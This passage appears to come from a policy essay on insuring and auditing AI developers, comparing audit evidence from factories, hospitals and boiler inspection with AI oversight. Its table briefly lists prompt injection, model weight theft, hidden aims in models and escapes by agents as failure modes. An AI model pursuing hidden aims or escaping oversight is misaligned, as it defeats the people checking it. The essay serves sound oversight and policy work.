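| Stable technology | A textile factory's boiler works in much the same way from one year to the next | Not met for models; mostly met for backups, staff access and approval procedures |
| Known failure modes | Gujarat's auditors had a fixed list of pollutants | Met for theft of weights and prompt injection; not met for new abilities or hidden aims |
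| Many comparable sites | 473 factories, 4,400 hospitals, 13,251 workplaces | Not met for developers; partly met for training runs and customer accounts within one company |
| Feedback from accidents | Injured workers file claims every year | Partly met for break-ins and escapes by agents; not met for catastrophes |
| A way to check the auditor | The colleges typically repeated a measurement within weeks | Met for logs and approvals; only partly met for a model's abilities and tendencies |

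Evidence from other industries is therefore most useful to an insurer when it covers ordinary security failures and checks whether staff follow the rules. The insurer can reasonably expect surprise inspections to reduce these failures somewhat, and auditors to report them more truthfully if they are well paid and not chosen by the developer. Regulators could test this by randomly selecting training runs or security teams for deeper inspection, as California did with workplaces.

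Very little of the evidence from other industries applies to a public reinsurer that pays only for catastrophes, but the reinsurer could still learn from how those industries built up their knowledge. Koivula and Tlaie recall that after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into today's TÜV inspection bodies. Boilers were similar to one another and failed often enough for inspectors to learn which faults mattered. Koivula and Tlaie want equivalent institutions for AI before the first disaster. That is sensible, but AI inspectors would have to start without a similar record of accidents to learn from.
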